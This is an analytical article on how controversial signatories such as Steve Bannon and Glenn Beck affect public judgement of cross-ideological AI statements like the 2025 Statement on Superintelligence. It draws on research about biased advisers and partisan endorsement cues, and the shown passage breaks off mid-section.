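# Reputational spillover from controversial signatories of cross-ideological AI statements

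## The Statement on Superintelligence and its unusual signatories

Reputational spillover occurs when one person's reputation changes how people judge the people, groups or causes associated with them, for example through a signature on a public statement. It matters most for cross-ideological statements, short public texts whose signatories come from opposed political camps and agree on little else. A prominent example in AI policy is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two right-wing American broadcasters, signed it alongside leading AI scientists, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry.

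### The text and its organiser

The statement is a single 30-word sentence. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the statement, issued *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) as the launch press release. It defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. FLI's web copy is now dated 27 March 2026, but the statement launched on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

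The sentence doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition, how anyone would establish that scientists agree, or what level of public support would be enough. That is probably part of why such a mixed group could sign it. The signatories even disagree about whether to call it a "ban", as most headlines did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

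FLI organised the statement, which means it drafted the text, invited signatories and published the list. It was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe. In March 2023 it had asked AI companies to pause the development of more powerful models, and none of the major companies did so, as CBS News noted in *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and FLI's president at the 2025 launch, said he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers this time too, without expecting them to sign. He said it was important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. FLI was therefore deliberately trying to damage the reputation of the companies' goal.

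The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gives a second aim: to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge is more than a large number of people privately agreeing. Each of them also knows that the others agree, and knows that the others know it. A sentence can't achieve that without names under it, which makes the signatory list at least as important as the text. (The signatory list, for present purposes, includes the question of which names the organiser and the press put first.)

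Within days, Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, told its audience that the statement had more than 29,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety later gave a figure of over 50,000 and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, a notable concession given that it had published a well-known letter of its own in 2023. By late July 2026 the count on the official site was 71,390, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō.

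### Who signed

Of those 71,390 people, only the few dozen whom FLI and reporters singled out at the launch matter to the press coverage.

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI scientists | Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who share a Turing Award; Stuart Russell |
| Other Nobel laureates | Daron Acemoğlu, Frank Wilczek, John C. Mather, Beatrice Fihn (Hinton makes five) |
| National security | Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser |
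| Religion | Evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI |
| Business | Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Virgin founder Richard Branson |
| Celebrities and authors | Prince Harry and Meghan, Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am, Yuval Noah Harari |
| Politics outside the US | Former Irish president Mary Robinson; several British and European parliamentarians |
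| US political media | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |

The signatories in the first two rows alone would have made a fairly ordinary AI safety letter. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," Tegmark said at the launch, and he saw the other signatories in the table as evidence that the criticism had spread. Some of them aren't hostile to the technology, such as will.i.am, who has embraced AI for making music. The religious signatories alone included people well to the political right. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* cited Moore, one of Donald Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, as a sign of concern among religious conservatives. The outlet disclosed that FLI is a donor to its publisher, so its enthusiasm for the coalition should be given somewhat less weight.

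Rice and Bannon are the two signatories furthest apart politically. Both worked in the White House, but for presidents whose supporters mostly detest each other.

### Bannon and Beck

Bannon was White House chief strategist during Trump's first term. He remains a Trump ally and hosts *War Room*, a political show whose audience is Trump's base. CBS News interpreted his and Beck's signatures as an attempt by FLI to appeal to the Make America Great Again movement while Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI, and that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had accused the AI company Anthropic of fear-mongering. FLI had little prospect of winning over those officials directly, but Bannon could talk to Trump's voters.

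Two criminal cases account for a good part of the distrust. In the first, Bannon refused to testify before the House committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A jury convicted him of contempt of Congress in 2022, and he served four months in prison. The Trump administration has since tried to undo the conviction. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the Supreme Court had thrown out the appeals ruling upholding it, which left a trial judge free to dismiss the case. In August that judge, Carl Nichols, declined because prosecutors had not properly explained why they wanted a dismissal, but he left them free to ask again (Associated Press, in WDBO's *Judge, for now, refuses to dismiss Steve Bannon's conviction*, 2026). They did so on 5 November (NBC News, relayed in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ moves to wipe out MAGA ally's contempt conviction*, 2026). A dismissal would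 be mostly symbolic, since Bannon has already served his sentence.

The second case concerns We Build the Wall, a private effort to put up a barrier on the border with Mexico. Bannon helped raise funds for it, and prosecutors said he redirected some of the money away from the project. Trump pardoned him in the federal case, but the New York state case continued, and in February 2025 he pleaded guilty to one count of a scheme to defraud. AP's *Trump ally Steve Bannon pleads guilty and avoids jail time* (2025) gives the sentence as a three-year conditional discharge, which means no prison if he stays out of trouble. The Washington Times (2025) adds that he may not lead a charity or nonprofit during those three years. That condition does not stop him from endorsing a nonprofit's statement. Still, this case is more awkward for an organiser than the first, because the offence was against people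 who had trusted a political campaign.

Bannon's admirers and critics mostly agree on these events but disagree about what they mean. Bannon has called the fraud case a "political persecution", and the Justice Department under Trump says that dropping the contempt case is "in the interests of justice". A *War Room* listener can see a man who went to prison because political opponents prosecuted him for refusing to help them investigate his own side. A critic sees someone who defied a legitimate inquiry into an attack on Congress, admitted to defrauding donors, and has a president who keeps trying to clear his record. Nichols, whom Trump appointed, doesn't fit neatly into either account. Totenberg and Kapasi (2026) lean towards the critics' view in their NPR report, *Supreme Court clears the way for Bannon contempt case to be dismissed*, where they describe Bannon as known for "a variety of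 legally questionable activities".

Beck, a conservative commentator and talk radio host, is a simpler case. FLI lists him under the name of his media company, Blaze Media. He brings conservative listeners who may not follow Bannon. His role as a conservative voice is enough to explain the left's distrust of him, without any court record. Gizmodo described him and Bannon together as right-wing media figures and Trump allies, and many readers would distrust him on the basis of that label alone.

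Neither man's reputation has much to do with AI. They are controversial signatories in the sense used here because a sizeable part of the intended audience distrusts them for reasons unrelated to the statement. Who counts as controversial therefore depends on the audience. Bannon isn't controversial among *War Room* listeners, but Susan Rice may well be.

### The pairing as the news

The subtitle of FLI's press release lists Bannon and Beck among the "initial signatories", directly after Bengio and Hinton and ahead of Rice, Wozniak, Branson, the Nobel laureates and a former head of state. FLI calls them "leading media voices" and does not mention their politics. The release quotes about a dozen people, including Prince Harry, Russell, Moore and Robinson, but not Bannon or Beck. Their names were useful to FLI regardless of what they had to say about AI.

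The press added the political label that FLI had left out. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) listed the broadcasters before the scientists in its headline and named both in its first sentence. Gizmodo's headline described Prince Harry and Bannon as joining forces. Transformer, as noted above, listed Bannon between Meghan Markle and the Pope's adviser. Futurism's *Steves Unite* played on the first name Bannon and Wozniak share, and CBS News used the phrase "unlikely allies". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) had a neutral headline above pictures of Harry, will.i.am and Bannon.

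These are a handful of outlets, not a full count of the coverage, and in several of them the royal couple was clearly the bigger draw. The best evidence is a single Associated Press story that ran in two forms. In the version by O'Brien (2025) that Fortune carried, the opening sentence names Bannon and Beck, and Fortune's *Prince Harry* topic page shows a headline in which Harry and Meghan join with Bannon and Wozniak. An Irish site ran the same story (O'Brien, *Harry and Meghan join call for ban on development of AI ‘superintelligence’*) with only the royals in the headline, and its first sentence refers to the two broadcasters only as "US conservative commentators". Readers of the Irish version would have had to look further to learn that Bannon was involved. How much a controversial name colours a statement therefore depends partly on editors, who choose which of the organiser's listed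 names to feature.

### From a list to a shared stage

FLI evidently judged that the mix had worked, because it repeated it. On 4 March 2026 it announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which participants had written over several workshops. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes 33 principles under five themes, including no legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives in some cases of serious harm. The declaration's text, at Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, also includes the 2025 prohibition with both of its conditions. A signatory of the declaration therefore endorses much more than a signatory of the October sentence did.

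The coalition also gained organisations. The logos on the site of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include those of the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America. Among individual endorsers, FLI now listed Bannon first and Rice second, with the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate Ralph Nader third. Beck was on the list again. Names like Bengio and Russell had led the list in October but now came after the political and religious figures.

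Six months later, on 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon also appeared together in person, at FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Several hundred people attended the all-day event, which was meant to push Congress to act faster on AI. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) called the two men a "rare pairing" and a sign of how AI is upending political alliances. CBS News also put the mismatch in its headline, *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026). Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue, and Bannon spoke straight after him.

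The thirty-word statement of October 2025 did not require anyone to address the policy differences that emerged when Sanders and Bannon spoke at a later summit in Washington. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that both men wanted tougher rules and thought the technology industry had too much power. But Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and "quarantine" the whole AI ecosystem from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) noted that they also disagreed about how to act in Washington. Sanders had a bill, while Bannon thought Congress would take too long and called for executive action. Sanders also described Trump's ignorance about AI as "truly embarrassing" at an event where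 the next speaker was one of Trump's best-known allies.

### One name, two readers

Few people who come across such a statement will study superintelligence before making up their minds. Many will instead judge the proposal by who supports it. These names serve as endorsement cues, and Bannon's can raise or lower support for the proposal.

Two readers who dislike Bannon could respond differently to the same launch story. The first reasons that he and Rice served rival presidents and would normally oppose each other, so a worry they share is unlikely to be a partisan invention. This reader takes his name as evidence of consensus because he is so far from the others on the list. The second notices that a man who pleaded guilty to fraud is among the people asking for trust. This reader might doubt the proposal itself, or Hinton or Bengio, who also signed it, or only FLI, which chose to put Bannon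 near the top. A reader could easily go on trusting Hinton about AI while thinking less of FLI for inviting Bannon.

Reputation can also pass in the other direction, since Bannon may gain standing by appearing beside Nobel laureates and a retired admiral. A critic of Bannon could see that as a drawback even while fully agreeing with the statement.

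## What an unexpected signature tells an audience

A reader who takes Steve Bannon's signature as evidence of consensus assumes that people learn more from someone who takes an unexpected position. This is often true, but only when the signature is surprising given what the signatory already wanted, and the signatory knows something relevant. It is not obvious that Bannon meets either condition.

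### Calvert's biased adviser

The political scientist Randall Calvert gave the classic account of this reasoning in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). In his model, a decision maker must choose between two options without being able to study them properly, and so consults an adviser who knows more, though still imperfectly. The decision maker hears only the adviser's recommendation but knows which way the adviser leans.

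Suppose a minister is keen to build a dam and can consult either a neutral engineer or one who has backed dams throughout her career. If the pro-dam engineer recommends building, the minister learns almost nothing, since that engineer would have said so in most circumstances. If she recommends against it, the problems must be bad enough to overcome her leaning. A "no" from the neutral engineer is weaker evidence, because a fairly minor problem could have produced it. A minister who is keen enough could reasonably go ahead despite the neutral engineer's "no", but would be foolish to ignore one from the pro-dam engineer.

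Calvert concluded that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek out advisers who share their own leaning, even when biased advice is no easier to get or more pleasant to hear. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy, where an adviser who unexpectedly opposes a plan can alert a leader to its harmful consequences before the leader commits to it.

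This has limits. A biased adviser rarely gives the surprising recommendation, so most of the time the advice is nearly worthless. The listener also has to believe the adviser is reporting honestly. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, whose information may be redundant, and a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias. As that bias grows, the leader may at first drop the aligned adviser to keep the better-informed one truthful. If it grows further, the leader drops the better-informed adviser instead.

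Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, put numbers on the value of surprise for newspaper endorsements. In their model, a newspaper receives a noisy signal about which presidential candidate is better, and endorses the Democrat if the signal exceeds a threshold $p$. Right-leaning newspapers have high thresholds and left-leaning ones have low thresholds. Readers know the threshold but see only the endorsement. A Democratic endorsement should then shift their estimate of the Democrat's relative quality by

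$$k \cdot \frac{\phi(p)}{1-\Phi(p)}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fraction is the average strength of a signal that clears the threshold, so it rises with $p$. The factor $k$ is larger when readers are unsure about the candidates, and smaller when the newspaper's own information is poor.

Chiang and Knight's 2009 manuscript has the New York Times with a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000, and the Dallas Morning News with a 17% chance. With those figures in the formula, an endorsement of Al Gore in Dallas would have been worth between seven and eight times as much as the one in New York. (The Dallas paper actually endorsed George W. Bush.)

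For AI statements, $k$ probably matters more than the fraction. If a signatory's information about a question is almost all noise, $k$ is close to zero for that question, and the signature is uninformative no matter how surprising it is.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let H be the hypothesis that concern about superintelligence rests on reasons that hold across parties. A reader initially gives H a probability of 0.30. Two people then sign a statement. One is an AI safety researcher whom everyone expected to sign, and the other is a broadcaster from a camp that usually opposes regulation.

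The weight of each signature depends on its likelihood ratio, the probability that the person would sign if H is true divided by the probability that they would sign if H is false. The researcher would be likely to sign in either case, so their ratio is only 1.5. The broadcaster would sign with probability 0.30 if H is true and 0.05 if it is false, a ratio of 6. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the prior odds by both ratios, which gives (0.30/0.70) × 1.5 × 6 ≈ 3.86, or a probability of about 0.79. The researcher's signature alone would have raised the probability from 0.30 to only 0.39.

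Now suppose the reader learns that the broadcaster has attacked technology companies for years. That hostility would have given it a 0.25 chance of signing even if H were false. The ratio falls to 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, and the probability of H is only about 0.44. This estimate is slightly too low, because hostility would also produce some signatures if H were true. Accounting for that, and assuming the hostility acts independently of everything else, raises the probability to about 0.53.

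Another problem is that the reader sees who signed but not who refused. Suppose the organiser invited twenty such broadcasters, none of them especially hostile to technology companies, and each decided independently. Even if H is false, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them signs. If the reader knows only that someone from this group accepted, the ratio is about 1.6 and the probability of H becomes 0.50.

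| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio for the broadcaster | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher signed; nothing yet about the broadcaster | none | 0.39 |
| The broadcaster also signed, with no other motive | 6 | 0.79 |
| Hostility to technology companies makes a signature likely even if H is false | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| The same hostility also adds signatures if H is true | 1.8 | 0.53 |
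| At least one of twenty invited broadcasters signed | 1.6 | 0.50 |

More names don't necessarily help either. Ten researchers with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise H from 0.30 to 0.96 if they had reached their views independently. If all ten signed because they trust the same colleague, they count as roughly one researcher and raise H only to 0.39. So the 71,390 signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence are hard to interpret without some idea of how many separate reasons the signatories had. Political distance between signatories is only a rough guide to that number, because people in opposed camps can share a motive, such as a dislike of Silicon Valley.

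H is also a claim about the politics of the concern, which is a separate question from whether superintelligence is dangerous. On the question of danger, the broadcaster's signature has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a political commentator has no special way of finding out. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio know the field, but by October 2025 their signatures were about as predictable as the New York Times's support for Gore. Readers could learn more from Hinton in 2023, when he left Google and began to warn publicly about a technology he had helped create.

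Some conservatives may have ignored Hinton because they suspected that AI risk was a Democratic talking point. Bannon's signature gives them a reason to drop that suspicion and consider Hinton's arguments, but it does not show that superintelligence is dangerous.

### Whether Bannon and Beck were unexpected

Bannon had spoken out on this subject well before October 2025. His show, *War Room*, had a transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, and Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's 2023 book, *Dark Aeon*. The book argues against transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits. In May 2025 Bannon told Axios that AI would destroy the entry-level jobs that people under 30 depend on. At the Washington assembly he also raised concerns about the industry's power and China.

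None of these reasons requires a view on whether a superintelligence would escape human control. They also make his signature fairly predictable. A regular *War Room* listener would have put the chance that he'd sign a statement against the AI companies well above the 0.05 in the example.

On the other side, signing had some drawbacks for Bannon, who was opposing his own president's AI policy alongside Susan Rice. His dislike of the companies was already known, but his willingness to act on it with such co-signatories was more surprising. It suggests that he either cared a good deal about the issue or expected his audience not to mind. For a reader who knows all this, the likelihood ratio is probably closer to 1.2 than to 6.

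Most readers don't know all this. Someone who knows Bannon only as a Trump ally, and who has heard that Trump's people favour AI, will find the signature very surprising and change their view a lot. The headlines about "unlikely allies" encouraged this reaction. The less a reader knows about Bannon, the stronger the evidence seems, so a good part of the persuasive effect comes from readers being poorly informed.

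Glenn Beck's signature was similarly predictable. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, helped Beck write *Dark Future* in 2023. In his Blaze Media column *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, Kendal says they warned in the book that rapid automation could destabilise the workforce faster than society could adapt. According to its subtitle, the book uncovers the next phase of the "Great Reset", a World Economic Forum initiative that many American conservatives regard as a plan for elite control. Beck was therefore worried about AI two years before FLI's statement, but as part of a wider worry about who holds power.

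Kendal's column is also a very clear example of the inference from unexpected agreement. He has opposed Sanders on health care, climate and economic policy, and was surprised to agree with nearly everything Sanders had written about AI. He argues that when a socialist and a free-market conservative diagnose the same disease, the symptoms are usually "too obvious to ignore".

Kendal's agreement with Sanders is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kendal also says he spent years fighting "Big Tech censorship" and shares Sanders's alarm about unaccountable technology oligarchs. Both men distrusted these companies before AI became the issue, so their agreement may partly reflect that older distrust. Kendal expects them to disagree quickly over solutions, since he is reluctant to call for any new regulation. The column is still decent evidence that jobs, privacy and concentrated power are real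 concerns across parties. It has little bearing on human extinction, which Kendal doesn't discuss.

FLI has emphasized this kind of agreement. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, named Bannon, Ralph Nader, Beck and Sanders and said AI was the only issue on which they were "fighting for the same thing". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* quoted him and added that such allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. The same article cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and effects on relationships. Bannon and Beck may be better guides to what worries the public than the scientists are. That would make them useful allies, but it would also mean they agree with the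 scientists less than the shared sentence suggests.

If the aim was to show that concern about AI isn't partisan, some less famous signatories were arguably better evidence. Mike Mullen, the retired admiral, isn't known for fighting technology companies, so there is no obvious explanation for his signature other than concern about AI. Johnnie Moore has advised Trump and has religious reasons of his own. Neither attracted nearly as many headlines as Bannon.

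### Newspapers, war and a health-care rumour

The reasoning so far describes how people should respond to an unexpected endorsement. Three American studies provide evidence on how they actually respond, and all find that surprise helps, though mostly by modest amounts.

Chiang and Knight used daily surveys of hundreds of voters before the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections to compare readers of the same newspaper before and after it published its endorsement. Their sample covered 32,014 people, about 12% of whom answered after the endorsement came out. They predicted each newspaper's choice from its ownership and its readers' politics, and treated unlikely choices as more credible. The most predictable endorsements, such as the New York Times's endorsement of Gore, won over less than 1% of readers. Two surprising ones, the Denver Post's endorsement of Gore and the Chicago Sun-Times's endorsement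 of Bush, each won over about 3%.

Those percentages come from the fitted model and aren't direct counts of people who changed their minds. The result is somewhat fragile. When Chiang and Knight allowed each newspaper's readers to follow their own trend during the campaign, the effect was significant only at the 90% level, and under another demanding check it wasn't statistically significant. The effect was stronger among moderates than in the whole sample. An estimate that ignored credibility showed almost no average effect of endorsements, which fits the idea that readers discount endorsements they could have predicted.

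In *Shot by the Messenger*, Baum and Groeling (2008) report an experiment on 1,610 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each student watched a news video about domestic surveillance and read a web report on the Iraq war, in one of eight versions. The versions varied whether members of Congress praised or criticised President Bush, whether those members were Democrats or Republicans, and whether the story carried CNN's or Fox's name. The students then rated Bush's handling of national security.

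Compared with Republican criticism of Bush, Democratic praise lowered the probability that independents disapproved of him by about 14 percentage points. In both messages, the speakers were harming their own party or helping the other one. Replacing Democratic criticism with Republican praise, both of which anyone would expect, made little difference.

The outlet mattered in the same way. Students who saw praise of Bush on a network they considered liberal had a 0.47 probability of disapproving of him, compared with 0.77 for those who saw criticism on a network they considered conservative. By that logic, a column agreeing with Sanders should be more persuasive in Blaze Media than in a left-wing magazine.

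Partisans responded mainly to politicians from their own party. Republican politicians who praised Bush instead of criticising him reduced disapproval among Republican students by nearly 22 points, but among Democrats by only about 6, which wasn't statistically significant. Democratic politicians likewise influenced Democrats and hardly affected Republicans. If AI works the same way, Bannon should mainly persuade people who already trust him, with some effect on independents and little on Democrats. That would still help FLI, which has many other signatories whom Democrats trust.

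Baum and Groeling used real news footage, so the videos differed in what the politicians said as well as in their party. They found so little Democratic praise of Bush that they presented favourable remarks by a Republican senator, Charles Grassley, as the words of a Democrat, Herb Kohl. Some of the effect may be due to the remarks themselves. The comparison between networks is better controlled because the stories were identical apart from the branding.

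The experiment closest to the AI case tested whether an unexpected source could change beliefs about "death panels", the false rumour that Barack Obama's 2010 health-care law would have officials decide whether elderly patients deserved care. In *What Works* (2017), Berinsky summarises the research and argues that people across the political spectrum were "far more likely" to reject the rumour when a Republican politician rebutted it, and that non-partisan corrections "do not work".

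The detailed results are weaker than this. In May 2010, 1,596 people read either no story, the rumour alone, or the rumour with one of three corrections. One correction quoted the American Medical Association and AARP, which represents older Americans. The other two added a quotation from a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman. Of those who saw the Republican's quotation, 58% rejected the rumour, compared with 50% of those who read no story. But in the full sample, the three corrections worked about equally well.

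The Republican's advantage appeared among the 876 people who passed two attention checks, and even there his lead over the Democrat wasn't statistically significant. Democrats and Republicans both seemed to respond to him most, which doesn't fit well with Baum and Groeling's account of partisans, though these subgroups were too small to be conclusive. A week later, the rate of rejection among people who had seen his quotation was about ten points lower, and the overall differences between the groups were no longer significant. An unexpected source probably helps with attentive readers for a short time. Many people who saw FLI's statement probably saw only a headline, so they resemble the inattentive part of the sample.

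All three studies use data from 2000 to 2010, and they concern individual politicians or newspapers whose leanings most of the audience already knew. A signatory list is harder to interpret because it contains dozens of names, and a reader has to notice and remember the unexpected one and know what that person would normally say. The 3% effect for a surprising newspaper endorsement is therefore a better starting point for estimating the effect of Bannon's signature than the jump from 0.39 to 0.79 in the invented example.

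### Agreement for opposite reasons

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement with an even stranger mix of signatories. The signatories accuse Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about its dangers. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the statement came out the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

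Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for decades, and the leaders of several organisations that want to pause AI development. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, also signed. He founded the accelerationist movement, whose members want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Other signatories include Émile Torres, a leading critic of that movement, and Joe Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon*. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

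Verdon's signature is the most eye-catching, but his reasons suggest that he doesn't fit the case of Calvert's adviser, even though he is an accelerationist calling the company unsafe. According to Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Verdon worries that Anthropic will use regulation to lock its competitors into safety requirements. He also blames the company for the removal of Jensen Huang at Nvidia, though Dellinger says no public evidence supports this. A man with those views would probably have signed a statement against Anthropic whether or not its safety practices were any good. In the worked example's terms, the probability of his signing if the charge is false is high, so his signature is weak evidence that the charge is true.

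FLI's leaders signed for nearly the opposite reason. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Max Tegmark warns of uncontrollable systems and human extinction, and Anthony Aguirre, now FLI's president, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI and to push for binding legislation that makes its competitors stop too. The two camps disagree about policy as well as their reasons for signing. Verdon fears something close to what Aguirre wants, and would presumably regard such a law as a disaster.

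The text's wording obscures this conflict. Its signatories complain that Anthropic has lobbied for "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety can take this to mean that the company weakened safety bills, which is one of the charges in the Center's own announcement, while Verdon can take it to mean that the company wants rules strict enough to exclude others. Dellinger thought the wording so vague that almost anyone could sign it. Such vagueness makes every signature weaker evidence, because people are more likely to sign for reasons unrelated to the claim that interests the reader.

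Even so, Aguirre and Verdon both think that Anthropic is gaining too much power and that its reputation for safety helps it do so. Because they disagree about almost everything else about AI, this shared view is less likely to be merely a product of one faction's ideology. Their signatures are evidence for it to the extent that rivalry and personal grievances don't explain them. They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic's systems are dangerous, and no evidence for any particular law.

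(It isn't even entirely clear which words everyone agreed on. FLI's announcement quotes the signatories as saying that "we must curb Anthropic's political influence", a phrase that does not appear in the published text.)

The more informative signatures may be those of AI safety researchers. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer, and some of the safety movement's largest donors were among its early investors, so criticism from that movement is more surprising than its criticism of an accelerationist company would be. It is closer to Baum and Groeling's example of Republicans attacking a Republican president. Hendrycks said that many safety groups had told him privately that they agreed with the statement but couldn't sign it without risking relationships or future funding. This claim deserves some scepticism, because the groups are anonymous and he has an obvious interest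 in making it. If he is right, signing was risky for people in that field, and readers should give more weight to those who signed and read less into the absence of those who didn't.

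## How a disliked signatory affects public support

A Democrat may recognize that Bannon's agreement with Susan Rice is unusual and still be less inclined to back a statement because he signed it. An endorsement that lowers support among people who dislike the endorser is called a negative cue. Several experiments on American voters have found this effect, and in some of them dislike changed people's views more than loyalty did. But these experiments mostly used one endorser at a time. Nobody appears to have tested an AI statement with a mixed signatory list, so it is uncertain whether Bannon's name raises or lowers public support overall.

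### From a name to a judgement

A disliked signatory reduces support only if the reader notices the name, recalls disliking the person, and infers whose side the proposal is on, and any of these steps can fail.

Many readers will have no opinion of a controversial signatory. YouGov's *Favorability of People and Countries* (2026), an April survey of American adults, found that only 5% had no opinion of Donald Trump. The share was much higher for four prominent figures in right-wing media: 31% for Tucker Carlson, 37% for Megyn Kelly, 38% for Candace Owens and 44% for Alex Jones. If Bannon and Beck are about as well known as these four, a third or more of adults have no opinion of them.

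Among people who recognise a political figure, opinions often differ widely by party. Pollsters ask about senators far more often than about people who sign AI statements, and recent ratings by party are hard to find for Bannon, Beck, Prince Harry or scientists such as Hinton. The closest comparisons are Carlson, whom Napolitan News Service (2026) asked about in late April, and two senators in YouGov's *More independents say Republican Party too extreme than say Democratic Party is* (2026), from June. Net favourability is the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one.

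| Person | Among Democrats | Among Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | +71 net | −67 net | YouGov |
| Ted Cruz | −69 net | +48 net | YouGov |
| Tucker Carlson | 60% unfavourable | 44% favourable | Napolitan News Service |

Carlson's ratings are probably the best guide to Bannon's, since both are broadcasters with a following on the right. Fewer than half of Republicans like Carlson, while most Democrats dislike him. If the same is true of Bannon, he repels more people in the opposing party than he attracts in his own. For most Republicans, Sanders was the controversial name at the Washington assembly. Ratings also change, so a signatory who helps a statement at its launch could hurt it three years later. Carlson's favourable rating among all voters fell by ten points between May 2023 and April 2026, to 27%.

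People's feelings about an endorser seem to explain much of how an endorsement affects their support. *Affect or Ideology?* (Fuller, de la Cerda and Rametta, 2023) analysed answers from 3,098 American adults about three bills: one to raise the federal minimum wage to $12 an hour, one to increase the border protection budget by 20%, and one to increase farm subsidies. The researchers attributed each bill at random to Republicans, Democrats or a nonpartisan group, and measured each person's ideology and how much warmer that person felt towards their own party than towards the other.

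Partisans responded to both parties' endorsements, but the other party's tended to have the larger effect. That effect was stronger among people with a wider gap in warmth between the two parties, whereas ideology didn't alter it in the same way. Independents barely responded to either party. This is an early working paper, and its conclusions aren't entirely consistent. At one point, Fuller and colleagues describe both feelings and ideology as integral to how people react to the other party. Still, the paper suggests that a Democrat who dislikes Bannon could reject his proposal for that reason alone, even if it fits Democratic values.

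People's opinion of a policy can change with which side they think it helps, even when nobody has endorsed it. PsyPost's *How a single detail about Trump radically changes partisan views on immigration* describes an experiment in which researchers told some respondents that migrants supported Trump. On a ten-point scale, Democrats' support for more immigration averaged 5.3 in the control group and 4.4 among those told this. Republicans' support averaged 3.0 and 4.3 respectively. The gap between the parties almost vanished because people had changed their minds about which party would gain the immigrants' votes.

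AI may be more open to this kind of inference than immigration is, because fewer people associate it with one party. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, 23% of Americans trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 25% trusted Republicans more. Most of the others trusted neither party or didn't know. A prominent signatory could therefore be a reader's first clue about which side a statement belongs to. This may change as opinion becomes more partisan. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but that Republicans had since become more favourable and Democrats much less so.

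If a Democrat infers from Bannon's signature that a prohibition on superintelligence is a right-wing project, Rice's signature on the same list can correct that impression, but it can't make the Democrat like Bannon.

### Two candidates who agreed

The best-known experiment on negative cues took place during the 2008 presidential election. In *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson (2012) asked Americans about immigration reform and housing foreclosures. For each policy, he randomly divided respondents into three groups. One read only a description, a second also read that Barack Obama supported the policy, and a third also read that John McCain did. He then compared respondents who had seen a candidate's name with those who hadn't, separately for Democrats and Republicans.

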